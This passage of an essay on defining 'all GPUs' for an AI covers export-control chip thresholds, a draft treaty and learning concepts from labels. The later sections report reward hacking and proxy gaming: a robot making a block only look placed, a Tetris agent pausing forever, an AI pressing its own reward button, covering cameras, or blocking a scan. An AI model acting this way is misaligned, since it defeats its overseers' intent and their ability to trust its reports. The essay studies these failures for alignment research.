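The easier procedure, also open to chips in the lower tier, let an exporter to China notify BIS and wait 25 days for a reply instead of applying for a full licence.

The words "designed or marketed" determine whether a chip is controlled only in the range from 1,600 to 4,800 TPP. At 4,800 and above, a chip is controlled whatever its purpose, though its purpose can qualify it for the easier procedure. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs 660 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and scores 660 × 8 = 5,280, so the rule controlled it. Nvidia then made the RTX 4090D for China, with about a tenth fewer working processor cores and a score of roughly 4,700. Its density of about 7.7 would put a data-centre chip in the upper tier, but the 4090D was not controlled because it is a gaming card.

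Nvidia's L40 uses the same silicon design as both gaming cards, but Nvidia sells it for data centres. It scores only 2,896, with a density of 4.8, yet the rule placed it in the lower tier of controls while leaving a faster gaming card uncontrolled. Nobody could have discovered why by measuring the two chips, so an AI applying this rule would also have to know how Nvidia designed and advertised them.

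BIS explained that it wanted to keep the limits from gradually covering more chips made for other uses. A purely numerical test would cover more of them over time because ordinary hardware keeps getting faster. The drawback of the purpose test is that it relies on advertising, which the manufacturer writes. The ceiling of 4,800 restricts how much a manufacturer can gain from wording its advertising to avoid the limits, but it also covers some gaming cards.

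Nvidia's other chip for the new limits, the H20, was for data centres, so it could avoid the limits only by having low enough performance figures. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2. But the H20 has the H100's full link speed, more memory than the original H100, and a faster connection to that memory. A chip running a finished language model often spends more time fetching weights from memory than multiplying them, so the H20 could outperform the H100 on some of this work despite having 15% of its TPP.

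| Chip | TPP | Links (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 19.5 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | 19.5 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |
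| L40 | 2,896 | About 64 | 4.8 | Not controlled | Lower tier |
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | About 64 | 8.7 | Not controlled | Controlled, easier procedure |
| RTX 4090D | About 4,700 | About 64 | 7.7 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

### Amendments since 2024

BIS had promised to keep the limits under review, and it has changed the rules around them many times. In April, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) made corrections and clarifications. In December, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory beside the processor in most AI chips.

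In April 2025 the government added the H20, which its definition had missed, to the export controls by name. It told Nvidia by letter that exports of the H20 to China now required a licence, as did exports of any chip that matched its memory or link speed. The published limits on TPP and density did not change.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) used the definition to set up worldwide licensing, under which most countries had a quota of 790 million TPP. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, equates this with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. Dividing the quota by the H100's TPP of 15,840 gives 49,874. BIS never enforced the rule.

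The next day, BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which covers chips whose purpose the factory may not know. A company that manufactures chips for other firms must presume that certain advanced chips belong in the upper tier and are for data centres, unless it has grounds to conclude otherwise, such as a transistor count below 30 billion confirmed by an approved packaging company. The presumption places the burden of proof on those who want a chip left out. That is reasonable when a mistake delays a shipment, but an AI that destroyed every advanced chip of unknown purpose would do far more harm.

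In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the rules for some controlled chips. Officials would now review exports to China case by case if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the TPP limit is again very close to an existing product. The policy also limits memory bandwidth, which the 2023 limits did not cover.

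The latest change concerns computing power rented remotely. Since 19 November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to have a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre in the world that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million "aggregate TPP". Another law firm's analysis, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), describes aggregate TPP as the sum of the individual chips' scores. At 15,840 per chip, the threshold is about 758 H100s.

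Anyone adding up chips has to define which ones to count together. The rule combines data centres if they are "linked", meaning their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that it does not clearly settle whether to combine separate customers. If two Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, well under the threshold, but together they have about 12.7 million, which is over it.

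This version of the target also depends on what people do with the chips. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show an online shop's customers. The same H100 can therefore fall inside or outside the restriction, depending on who rents it and what they use it for.

In the new rule, following a presidential order, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "Artificial Intelligence". The change has no effect on any chip's TPP. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the upper tier still consists of chips that meet set thresholds for TPP and performance density.

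The parts of the rules written in ordinary words have been less stable than the numbers. The 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China but did not state whether that included renting out computing power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that supplying computing power as a service fell outside its regulations. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now maintains the 2023 wording covered such rentals all along. A company could have read the rule carefully and followed BIS's advice, yet still have been wrong under the later interpretation.

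### The draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty is intended to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The treaty's definitions are in *Article II*, which starts with a broad class and narrows it.

The broad class is "advanced computer chips", meaning chips made with a manufacturing process at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre generation, which dates from about 2011. AI chips are the specialised chips in this class that are "designed primarily for AI computations", including both training and running models. The definition includes GPUs, TPUs and other accelerators, and may also include hardware built for another purpose that people can effectively repurpose for AI.

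This definition settles some borderline cases. The Taalas chip counts, because running a model is enough. An optical processor made with an older process does not count, however fast it is, because it falls outside the broad class. Gaming cards are less clear. Nvidia did not design them primarily for AI, so the first part of the definition seems to exclude them, but the list includes GPUs without qualification. According to a note in the text, an annex would have to define AI chips more precisely, but the definition comes without one.

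The treaty is more exact about quantity. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, which is 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 15,840 TPP. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which is 16 × 15,840 = 253,440 TPP. Chips belong to the same cluster if any of the following is true:

- they are physically in the same place;
- the connections between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
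- they are networked to perform workloads together.

The last of these would cover a project like SETI@home if its volunteers' AI chips exceeded the limit between them.

Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and therefore permitted, but three in one building are a covered cluster. One GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's cabinet of 72 newer GPUs, equals about 182 H100s. The RTX 4090 has exactly a third of the H100's TPP, so 48 of them reach the limit. If gaming cards count as AI chips, a gaming café with 49 of these cards would be a covered cluster, because being in the same place is enough. The annex would have to address such cases.

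The figure of 16 follows from the treaty's proposed ban on training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a run of that size would take them two years. Very few private individuals own that many. The limit is still a judgement, since the book describes a limit of eight as clearly safe, and *Article II* leaves assessing and revising such limits to other articles and to the ISIA, the international agency the treaty would create.

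The US threshold for data centres is about 47 times higher than the treaty's limit, although both use TPP. BIS wants to keep certain companies from renting enough computing power to train advanced models, while MIRI wants to know about every group of chips that could help train one. Someone instructing an AI could also use TPP, but they would have to set the limit to suit their own purpose.

### A limit that nobody amends

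Nvidia designed the H20 and the RTX 4090D to score within 2% of a limit, and gave the A800 and H800 links just slow enough to avoid one. It could do this because the limits were public, and it had good reason to because staying within them gave it access to a large market. In each case BIS had measured a property that usually accompanies usefulness in AI, and Nvidia reduced that property while keeping much of the usefulness. Designers can do the same with any fixed proxy they know about and have time to study.

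A fixed limit is safer for "all GPUs that exist now" than the history of export controls suggests. If an AI acted once, on existing hardware, and no chip designer had seen its definition, nobody would have built a chip to fit just outside it. But the AI could not reuse the export controls' limit of 4,800, because it would then miss every H20 that Nvidia has already sold.

Lowering the limit would not solve this. The H20, a data-centre chip, has a TPP of 2,368, while the RTX 4090D, a gaming card, has about 4,700, so any limit low enough to include the H20 also includes the RTX 4090D. Moving the limit only exchanges one kind of error for the other, because TPP doesn't measure what distinguishes the two kinds of chip. Adding memory as a second measure would help here, since the H20 has 96 gigabytes and the RTX 4090D has 24. A large advantage of a numerical definition is that the people writing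 it can test such combinations on every chip now on sale, though not on chips that don't exist yet.

A definition meant to cover future hardware would need amending, as the BIS rules did. The A800 was on the market for about a year before BIS changed the rule, and the H20 for more than a year before the letter to Nvidia. Without amendments, those chips would have stayed outside the definition permanently. If the limit is never raised, the definition will also cover more and more ordinary products, eventually including the processors in cheap laptops. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, was already above 4,800 when BIS adopted TPP, and its successor, the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 6,700.

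One could build the amendment into the definition by setting the limit relative to other chips, for example at a quarter of the TPP of the fastest one in existence. This limit keeps up with progress, but it fails if the AI removes its targets. Each time it removes the fastest chips, the limit falls, so an AI that keeps recalculating the limit ends up treating every computer as a target. To prevent this, the definition would have to use the fastest chip on a fixed date, which makes the limit a fixed number again.

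BIS can also tolerate a crude definition because the consequences of a chip meeting it are mild. The owner keeps the chip, and an exporter can apply for a licence, so officials can consider the purpose and the customer before anything irreversible happens. An AI told to act on everything above a limit has no such review stage, but the instruction could add one by allowing a third outcome, in which the AI leaves a device alone and refers it to a person. Chips near the limit, or of unknown make, would be obvious candidates for referral. Referral works only while people are available to answer, and it would be slow if many devices needed a decision.

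If people remain available, the AI also needs to know whose amendments count and whether they can change what an earlier instruction meant, as BIS's reading of "for an entity" did. If nobody is available, the AI could revise the definition itself by asking which new chips must be covered to serve the purpose of the original limit. But that would depend on the AI's judgement of what the purpose requires, and a number is useful partly because it avoids relying on that judgement.

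A more cautious choice is to give the definition an expiry date, after which the AI stops applying it unless someone renews it. The AI would then miss accelerators made later, so an expiry date suits an instruction about the GPUs that exist now much better than one about every GPU that will ever exist.

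## Teaching the target from labelled examples

Developers could specify the target without writing a definition by labelling a set of devices "GPU" or "not a GPU" and training an AI to reproduce the labels. This suits concepts that people can recognise more easily than define. It also improves on showing a single H100 and saying "this kind of thing", because the negative examples help to show which kind the developers mean.

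Training brings the AI's answers closer to the labels and gives it a rule it can apply to devices it has never seen. The rule may be a list of attributes, a typical case for comparison, or a store of remembered examples. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) traces all three forms in both human and machine learning. It also points out that the mathematical theories of learning mostly assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. There are no general guarantees for cases that differ from the training data, as next year's chips will.

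### Three rules for eight devices

Suppose the developers want the AI to recognise accelerators and start with eight labelled devices. The positive examples are four gaming cards, two from Nvidia and two from AMD. The negative examples are an Intel network card, a Creative sound card, a Samsung memory module and a Seagate hard disk. At least three rules fit all eight labels: "contains a parallel arithmetic chip", "is a board with a large cooler" and "is a product of Nvidia or AMD".

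A device can have or lack each of these three features, which gives eight combinations. The training set contains only two of them, devices with all three features and devices with none. Real hardware supplies the other six:

| Device | Parallel arithmetic chip | Board with a large cooler | Product of Nvidia or AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Arc gaming card | Yes | Yes | No |
| H100 under a flat liquid-cooled plate | Yes | No | Yes |
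| Google TPU under a flat liquid-cooled plate | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia network switch with a large heat sink | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hi-fi amplifier board with a large heat sink | No | Yes | No |
| AMD server CPU, not yet installed | No | No | Yes |

Only the "parallel arithmetic chip" column gives the answers the developers want. They can rule out the other two rules by adding one example, a TPU labelled as positive. But "draws more than 100 watts" also fits all nine examples, and it would make an electric kettle a target. If they add a kettle as a negative example, "electronic device that draws more than 100 watts" still fits.

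No finite set of examples rules out every wrong way to label new devices. Twenty new devices can be labelled in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways, all logically compatible with the examples so far. How the AI labels them depends on which rules its training method favours, usually simple ones based on conspicuous features.

Testing the AI on held-back labelled examples, as developers usually do, does not reveal the problem either. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) explain why by considering all rules whose error on the training source is below some small number ε. Any two of these rules give nearly identical answers on further cases from that source, so held-back cases cannot show which rule the AI has learned. To find out, someone has to test the AI on cases where the rules disagree.

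### Systems that learned the wrong feature

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and pits, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level.

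This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training. In a related experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That choice is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in training had settled whether colour or shape mattered.

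Varying the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level then found coins anywhere in the level.

Two per cent is not always enough, however. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) varied the share of training levels that separated the real goal from a proxy in three maze games. With standard training, agents pursued the proxy until this share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. The paper also considers training that stops within ε of the best possible average score. It proves that an agent that always follows the proxy can meet that standard if separating levels make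 up no more than a share ε of the training levels. The same reasoning applies to labels. If one labelled device in a thousand is a TPU, a rule that misses every TPU can still be 99.9% accurate.

Their remedy is to keep training the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best achievable score. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze then gets more and more mazes where ignoring the cheese lowers its score. In theory this prevents goal misgeneralization within the range of levels available, and in practice it usually helped. But it did worse than standard training in one game when the program had to estimate the best achievable score from experience. The method also requires somebody to score the unusual levels correctly. For GPUs, somebody would have to know the right label for each strange device the search finds, which is hardest for borderline cases.

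Image classifiers still learn the wrong feature from ordinary training. In Waterbirds, a standard test, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that a normally trained classifier was right only 57.3% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. Slightly altering the training images flipped its predictions much more often for birds on the unusual background, because it had fitted those images one by one instead of by its general rule. Giving such images more weight in training raised accuracy on the worst combination to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when people labelled the exceptions by hand.

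A classifier can keep relying on a wrong feature even after people identify it and try to remove it. In a large collection of skin images, coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside harmless lesions. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a system that put such features into words, including "orange circular marker", without being told to look for them. Adding a patch to images of cancers made the classifier miss 74.9% of those it had previously caught. After the researchers removed the suspect training images, the figure was still 59.9%.

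### Learning several rules and asking which is meant

If the examples fit several rules, the AI could learn more than one and then ask which the developers intended. Lee, Yao and Finn's method, DivDis, follows these two stages. In their example, photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand fit both "sort by animal" and "sort by background". The developers can show which rule they meant by labelling one picture of a cow in a desert.

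DivDis trains a network with two or more outputs, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. It needs labelled training cases and a further set of unlabelled cases in which the features come apart. Apart from an optional term, it minimises

errors on labelled cases + λ × mutual information on unlabelled cases

where λ is a weight. Mutual information measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head could give the opposite of every answer from the other head while relying on the same feature. In the second stage, the program picks the unlabelled cases on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and the program keeps the head that was right most often.

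Lee and colleagues tested this on a harder version of Waterbirds with no exceptions in the labelled images. DivDis scored 82.4% on the worst combination, compared with 34.8% for a pair of networks trained in the usual way. It did better with four well-chosen labels than two methods of retraining an ordinary classifier did with 128.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, has a similar approach called concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations where its usual features no longer occur together. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, he describes an AI trained on smiling faces captioned "happy" and unsmiling faces captioned "sad". When the AI meets a sad face captioned "happy", it should notice that its concept could refer to either the expression or the caption, and offer both interpretations.

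*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied this to the video game of the same name. The agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward, and produced two guesses about what the original reward had been for. A person looked at one image representing each guess and chose the one with the coin. After further training on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. A standard agent got it in 59.1%, slightly more than the 55.5% for a program that only moved right. An agent that pursued both guesses equally, without asking anyone, got it in 65.4%, so the person's choice added about six percentage points.

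The latest version of the method makes the heads disagree only on the cases where they already differ most. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 70.9% on the worst combination in ordinary Waterbirds, compared with 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for standard training. Its lead over DivDis is smaller than the variation between DivDis runs. The new method's main advantage is that users can specify how often they expect the features to indicate different labels. It does badly if they set this figure too high, and the heads can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

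Benoit, Jiang and colleagues had already found, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), that such methods depend heavily on the unlabelled cases, and that adding more heads does not remove this dependence. Armstrong gives a reason in the AXRP interview. A picture of two handwritten zeros, one above the other, seems to have two features, but every curve of every digit is also a feature that a classifier could use. The unlabelled pictures determine which of these hundreds of features occur separately, and so which questions the AI can ask.

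For GPUs, the unlabelled set could be photographs and data sheets of all the hardware now on sale. It would include liquid-cooled TPUs, so the AI could ask whether coolers matter. Kinds of chip that nobody has made yet would be missing. For example, an AI trained in 2015 on the hardware of the time could not have asked whether a chip with a model's weights built into it should count.

### Device, image, belief and button

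Even a person's answer to the right question is only evidence about the device. A camera photographs the device, and a labeller looks at the image, forms a belief about the device and presses a button. The developers want the AI to learn about the device, but the training data records button presses.

Yudkowsky, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, illustrates this problem with a strawberry on a pedestal. He argues that the later links in the chain from strawberry to label predict the labels better than the strawberry does, because they reflect both the strawberry and every mistake made along the way. If the labeller slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, a theory about the button can explain that label but no theory about strawberries can.

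The same happens with GPUs. Suppose a labeller judges 1,000 devices and gets ten wrong. Five are empty display cards that look real. Three are GPUs of a model that someone had told her was a network card. The other two are slips of the finger. An AI that understands the whole chain can then fit the labels in four ways:

| What the AI's rule refers to | Labels it predicts correctly | What the AI would do with the rule |
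|---|---|---|
| The device is a GPU | 990 | Act on GPUs |
| The image looks like a GPU | 995 | Act on display cards and miss GPUs in plain boxes |
| The labeller believes it is a GPU | 998 | Also repeat her mistake about the misdescribed model |
| The button gets pressed | 1,000 | Count anything that leads to a press, including a press by the AI |

More labels make this worse. Suppose the AI favours the rule that gives the shortest complete account of the labels, counting both the rule and a list of its exceptions. If ten of the 1,000 labels break the rule "is a GPU", listing them takes about 78 bits. The button rule has no exceptions to list, but it is longer to state because it has to describe the labeller and the causes of her slips. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, the list of exceptions grows to about 8,070 bits, while the description of the labeller stays about the same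 length. The button rule eventually gives the shorter account, and it does so after fewer labels if the AI already understands people well.

A milder version of the problem arises without any labeller. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, points out that an AI never receives a strawberry itself, only a pattern of pixels. If its goal concerns the pixels, it can succeed by putting a picture of one in front of its camera. Likewise, an AI with the goal of having no camera show a working GPU could cover the lenses and leave the GPUs running.

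Something similar has happened with a real robot. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* passes on an account from Chelsea Finn, one of the researchers behind DivDis. Her team trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. Instead, the robot held the block some distance from the slot, in a position where the block looked to the cameras as if it were inside. The team apparently fixed this by also giving the robot its joint positions.

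Extra sensors are the most practical remedy for errors about images. An AI looking for GPUs could check power use, heat and network traffic as well as appearance, and an empty display card would fail the three added checks. But extra sensors don't correct errors about the labeller's beliefs or the button.

For those later links, Yudkowsky suggests a learning method that separates the AI's model of the device from its model of the labeller, and lets the concept use only the model of the device. He objects that the AI could still learn the forbidden rule indirectly, as a very complicated property of the device's shape and markings that amounts to "whatever would convince this labeller". Developers might prevent this by capping how complex the concept can become once it works well enough. That seems more promising for GPUs than for strawberries, because engineers know roughly how complicated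 a correct description of a GPU should be. Checking whether the cap has worked would involve reading the learned concept from the network.

Armstrong is more optimistic. In the AXRP interview he accepts that the rule about labels will always fit the training data best, but expects the rule about real things to be among the next best and fairly easy to find. Developers could then exclude the rule about labels and take the next candidate. He says he believes this strongly but has not proved it.

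Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questions this aim in the comments on Arbital's list of open problems. He sees little hope that an AI will extend a concept such as "burrito" in the intended way. He would rather define a burrito as whatever some real checking process would accept given enough time, and train the AI to predict the result. This deliberately makes the labeller's judgement the target. Yudkowsky responds to this general approach by warning that a learning system may look fine in tests and go wrong only when it matters.

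Christiano's suggestion fits GPUs quite well, since a team of engineers examining a device on a bench can usually identify it and is much harder to fool than someone glancing at a photograph. The engineers must still be beyond the AI's influence, and they would need a policy on borderline cases.

### Drawing the boundary narrowly

Developers who cannot tell which rule an AI has learned could at least ask it to stay close to the examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains this with numbers. Someone has a category in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several rules fit:

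| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

An ordinary learner tends to choose the simplest rule, "all odd numbers". A conservative learner looks for a fairly simple rule that accepts as few cases as possible, such as "odd numbers from 3 to 19" or "primes from 3 to 19". A list of the positive examples is narrower still, but it isn't simple and accepts no new cases.

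The method is meant for tasks such as making a burrito that is safe to eat. Suppose developers show an AI five good burritos and five things that are not burritos. The simplest rule that separates them probably doesn't mention poison, so the AI might add some. The developers could include a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might then use ricin, and if they ruled that out, a radioactive isotope. With a conservative boundary, they don't have to think of every poison, because none of the five good burritos contained any and a poisoned one therefore falls outside the boundary. The boundary has to enclose the burritos themselves, not pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look identical to a safe one.

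A commenter on the page proposed the simpler method of training an ordinary classifier but penalising false positives 100 times as heavily as false negatives. This helps when the training examples force the AI to choose between the two errors, but not with the eight devices above, because all three rules classify them correctly and so incur no penalty. To be conservative there, the AI has to prefer a narrower rule even though the data does not require it.

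### One burrito or every GPU

An AI asked for a burrito has to make only one. False negatives do almost no harm, even if its boundary excludes most of the world's burritos, because the AI can make a kind that the boundary includes. A very narrow boundary is therefore a good choice.

An AI told to act on all GPUs has to cover every GPU that exists, so each one its boundary leaves out is a failure. In the number example, suppose the person meant all 50 odd numbers from 1 to 99. The rule "primes from 3 to 19" accepts only seven of them. Any of the seven will do if the task is to name one number in the category, but the rule misses 43 if the task is to name them all.

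Being conservative makes the AI safer on the six devices in the first table, but only by leaving targets out. The narrowest rule that fits the eight training examples requires all three features: a parallel arithmetic chip, a large cooler and a maker that is Nvidia or AMD. This rule excludes all six devices, which is correct for the switch, the amplifier and the CPU but wrong for the Intel card, the liquid-cooled H100 and the TPU. A rule that requires at least one of the features includes all six, so it covers the three targets but wrongly includes the switch, the amplifier and the CPU.

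The omissions would be concentrated among the newest designs and the most specialised data-centre hardware, which differ most from the training examples and are also the most useful for training advanced AI. A narrow boundary based on gaming cards might include the GPUs in millions of home computers but miss those in the largest clusters.

Arbital's list of open problems also includes the task of painting all cars on Earth pink. The page rules out painting everything pink to make sure no possible car is missed, which would be the opposite way of avoiding a decision about what counts as a car. An instruction with both "all" and "only" therefore needs examples on both sides of the boundary. For GPUs, the developers could include many unusual accelerators as positive examples and many harmless machines that closely resemble accelerators as negative ones.

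### Asking about unclear cases

The AI can ask a person about cases that fall between the clear positives and the clear negatives. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, worked out how much human effort this takes for one cautious method. Suppose the AI describes chips by speed alone, and an expert has labelled chips of 3,000 and 9,000 TPP as targets and chips of 100 and 800 TPP as non-targets. The AI then accepts everything between 3,000 and 9,000, rejects everything between 100 and 800, and asks about the rest. Each answer enlarges one of the known regions. With more properties, the regions become solid shapes stretched around the labelled points.

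This method never gives a wrong label, provided each category forms a single region without dents or gaps. The number of questions it needs grows no faster than (log T)ᵈ, where T is the number of cases and d the number of properties. For a million cases, log T is about 13.8. Ignoring constant factors, which the formula does not give, the limit is about 14 questions with one property, 190 with two and 2,600 with three. With six properties it is almost seven million, more than the number of cases, so the formula no longer guarantees any saving. Réveillard and colleagues therefore also offer a version that guesses the label of any case close enough to a known region, but it makes some errors.

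Labelling is easier for manufactured goods such as chips because factories make thousands or millions of copies of each design. One answer about a design applies to every unaltered copy, so the number of questions depends on how many designs exist rather than how many chips.

The estimate also assumes that the cases arrive at random. If an adversary always presents a chip halfway between the slowest known target and the fastest known non-target, any method will either keep needing new labels or keep making mistakes. Chip designers who know where the boundary lies could do this, much as Nvidia did with export limits.

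*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) deals with irreversible mistakes, which are the relevant kind if the AI destroys what it classifies. The AI acts alone only if an earlier case is within a distance of T raised to the power −1/(n+1), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of properties. Otherwise it asks for help. For a million decisions, the maximum distance is 0.001 with one property and 0.1 with five. As T grows, the share of cases in which the AI has to ask and the expected harm both shrink towards zero.

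Both methods need a description in which unusual cases look unusual. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert program for help when it was uncertain. Asking improved its results, but the agent rarely asked when it reached the misplaced coin. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent was unsure of its next move, and about as well as asking when the best detection method flagged an unfamiliar scene. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent had no internal representation of the coin, because it could succeed in training without one.

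An AI that learned to recognise GPUs by their coolers could fail in the same way. It might confidently label a liquid-cooled TPU "not a GPU" and never ask. Asking therefore works best alongside methods such as DivDis, which look for other rules that fit the same examples instead of waiting for the AI to be unsure.

Questions can also go wrong because the AI decides how to ask them. A natural way to settle a doubt is to run an experiment, such as building a test object and seeing whether the labeller presses the button. If the AI builds a convincing plastic strawberry, she presses the button, and the AI records plastic strawberries as correct. It could also test the button rule directly by pressing the button when no strawberry is present, which would produce a positive label, as the rule predicts. Yudkowsky concludes that real experiments of this kind always favour the later links in the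 chain, because the AI has interfered with the channel that was supposed to show it what people meant.

He suggests the AI should instead describe the rival concepts and ask which one people intended, or describe a hypothetical object from several sides, including facts a camera would miss. For a GPU, the AI might ask, "This card has a cooler and a maker's label but no chip inside. Does it count?" The labeller can answer that correctly, although she would have been wrong if she had seen only a photograph of the card. Engineers could also choose the test devices themselves and open each one before labelling it. Each label then takes far more work than glancing at a picture, and the AI still has some influence over the answers as long as it decides which details to mention.

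## Telling the AI in ordinary words

If an AI can ask an engineer about a card with no chip inside and understand the answer, developers may be able to tell it in English what to look for, instead of giving it a formula or a set of labelled examples. Language models make this a serious option because their training text includes data sheets, product reviews, export rules and arguments between hardware enthusiasts, which cover most of the ways people use the word "GPU".

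### The case for plain language

Many of the failures described so far happen because the AI lacks knowledge that people take for granted. A classifier trained on only eight devices has no way to learn that coolers are irrelevant. A language model can explain that an H100 is a GPU without a monitor socket, that a TPU does similar work but is not strictly a GPU, and that a hi-fi amplifier is neither. Nobody has to anticipate optical chips, because the model can read a description of one and work out what it can do.

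Developers can also tell a language model the purpose behind the instruction. They might write: "Find every chip that would make a real difference to training large AI models, whatever its maker calls it. Leave out machines that vital services depend on. Ask if you are unsure." This covers the TPU and leaves out the Taalas chip, which cannot train anything. The 2022 US export rule missed the H800, but this instruction would probably have covered it, because an AI that knew the purpose could see that the chip was still very useful for training.

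People already instruct each other in ordinary words. They ask a removal firm to move their furniture without defining "furniture". Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* describes how many people who work on language models now laugh at the old worry that an AI asked for paperclips would wipe out humanity to make them. They say a language model just helps in the normal human way.

An AI that shares people's concepts also shares the gaps in them. In 2022, well-informed readers disagreed about whether "melt all GPUs" included future GPUs. An AI with a perfect command of English could not have told which reading was right, though it could have listed the readings and asked. Plain language makes it much easier to express a criterion, but someone still has to choose one.

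### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

An AI can also know exactly what people mean by "GPU" and still pursue something else. Byrnes illustrates this with a man called Ahmed, who stands in a queue and gets an ice cream. Someone watching learns what Ahmed wants and what queueing leads to, but this gives them no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. Similarly, an AI could learn exactly which objects its developers want it to act on without coming to want that itself.

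Byrnes thinks today's language models largely escape this problem because of how they learn. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to produce whatever text comes next, so it learns to write what people write. If engineers in the training text usually answer honestly when someone asks them for a list of GPUs, the model will tend to do so too. Byrnes attributes about 99% of a current model's competent behaviour to this kind of imitation. He illustrates this with a difficult mathematical proof, using partly invented numbers. A model might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after all later training, so pretraining raises the probability by a far larger factor than later training does.

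He expects future AI to get its abilities mainly from reinforcement learning, as he believes human brains do. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores what the AI does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Programmers write that function in a language such as Python, so it can score only what the code can compute. In a well-known case, a program learning to play Tetris avoided losing by pausing the game forever.

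Rewarding an AI for every GPU that stopped answering a network scan would encourage it to block the scan, even if it could explain perfectly what the programmers had meant. Byrnes therefore expects a return of the failures that dominated older writing on AI risk, in which an AI grants wishes word for word, like a genie.

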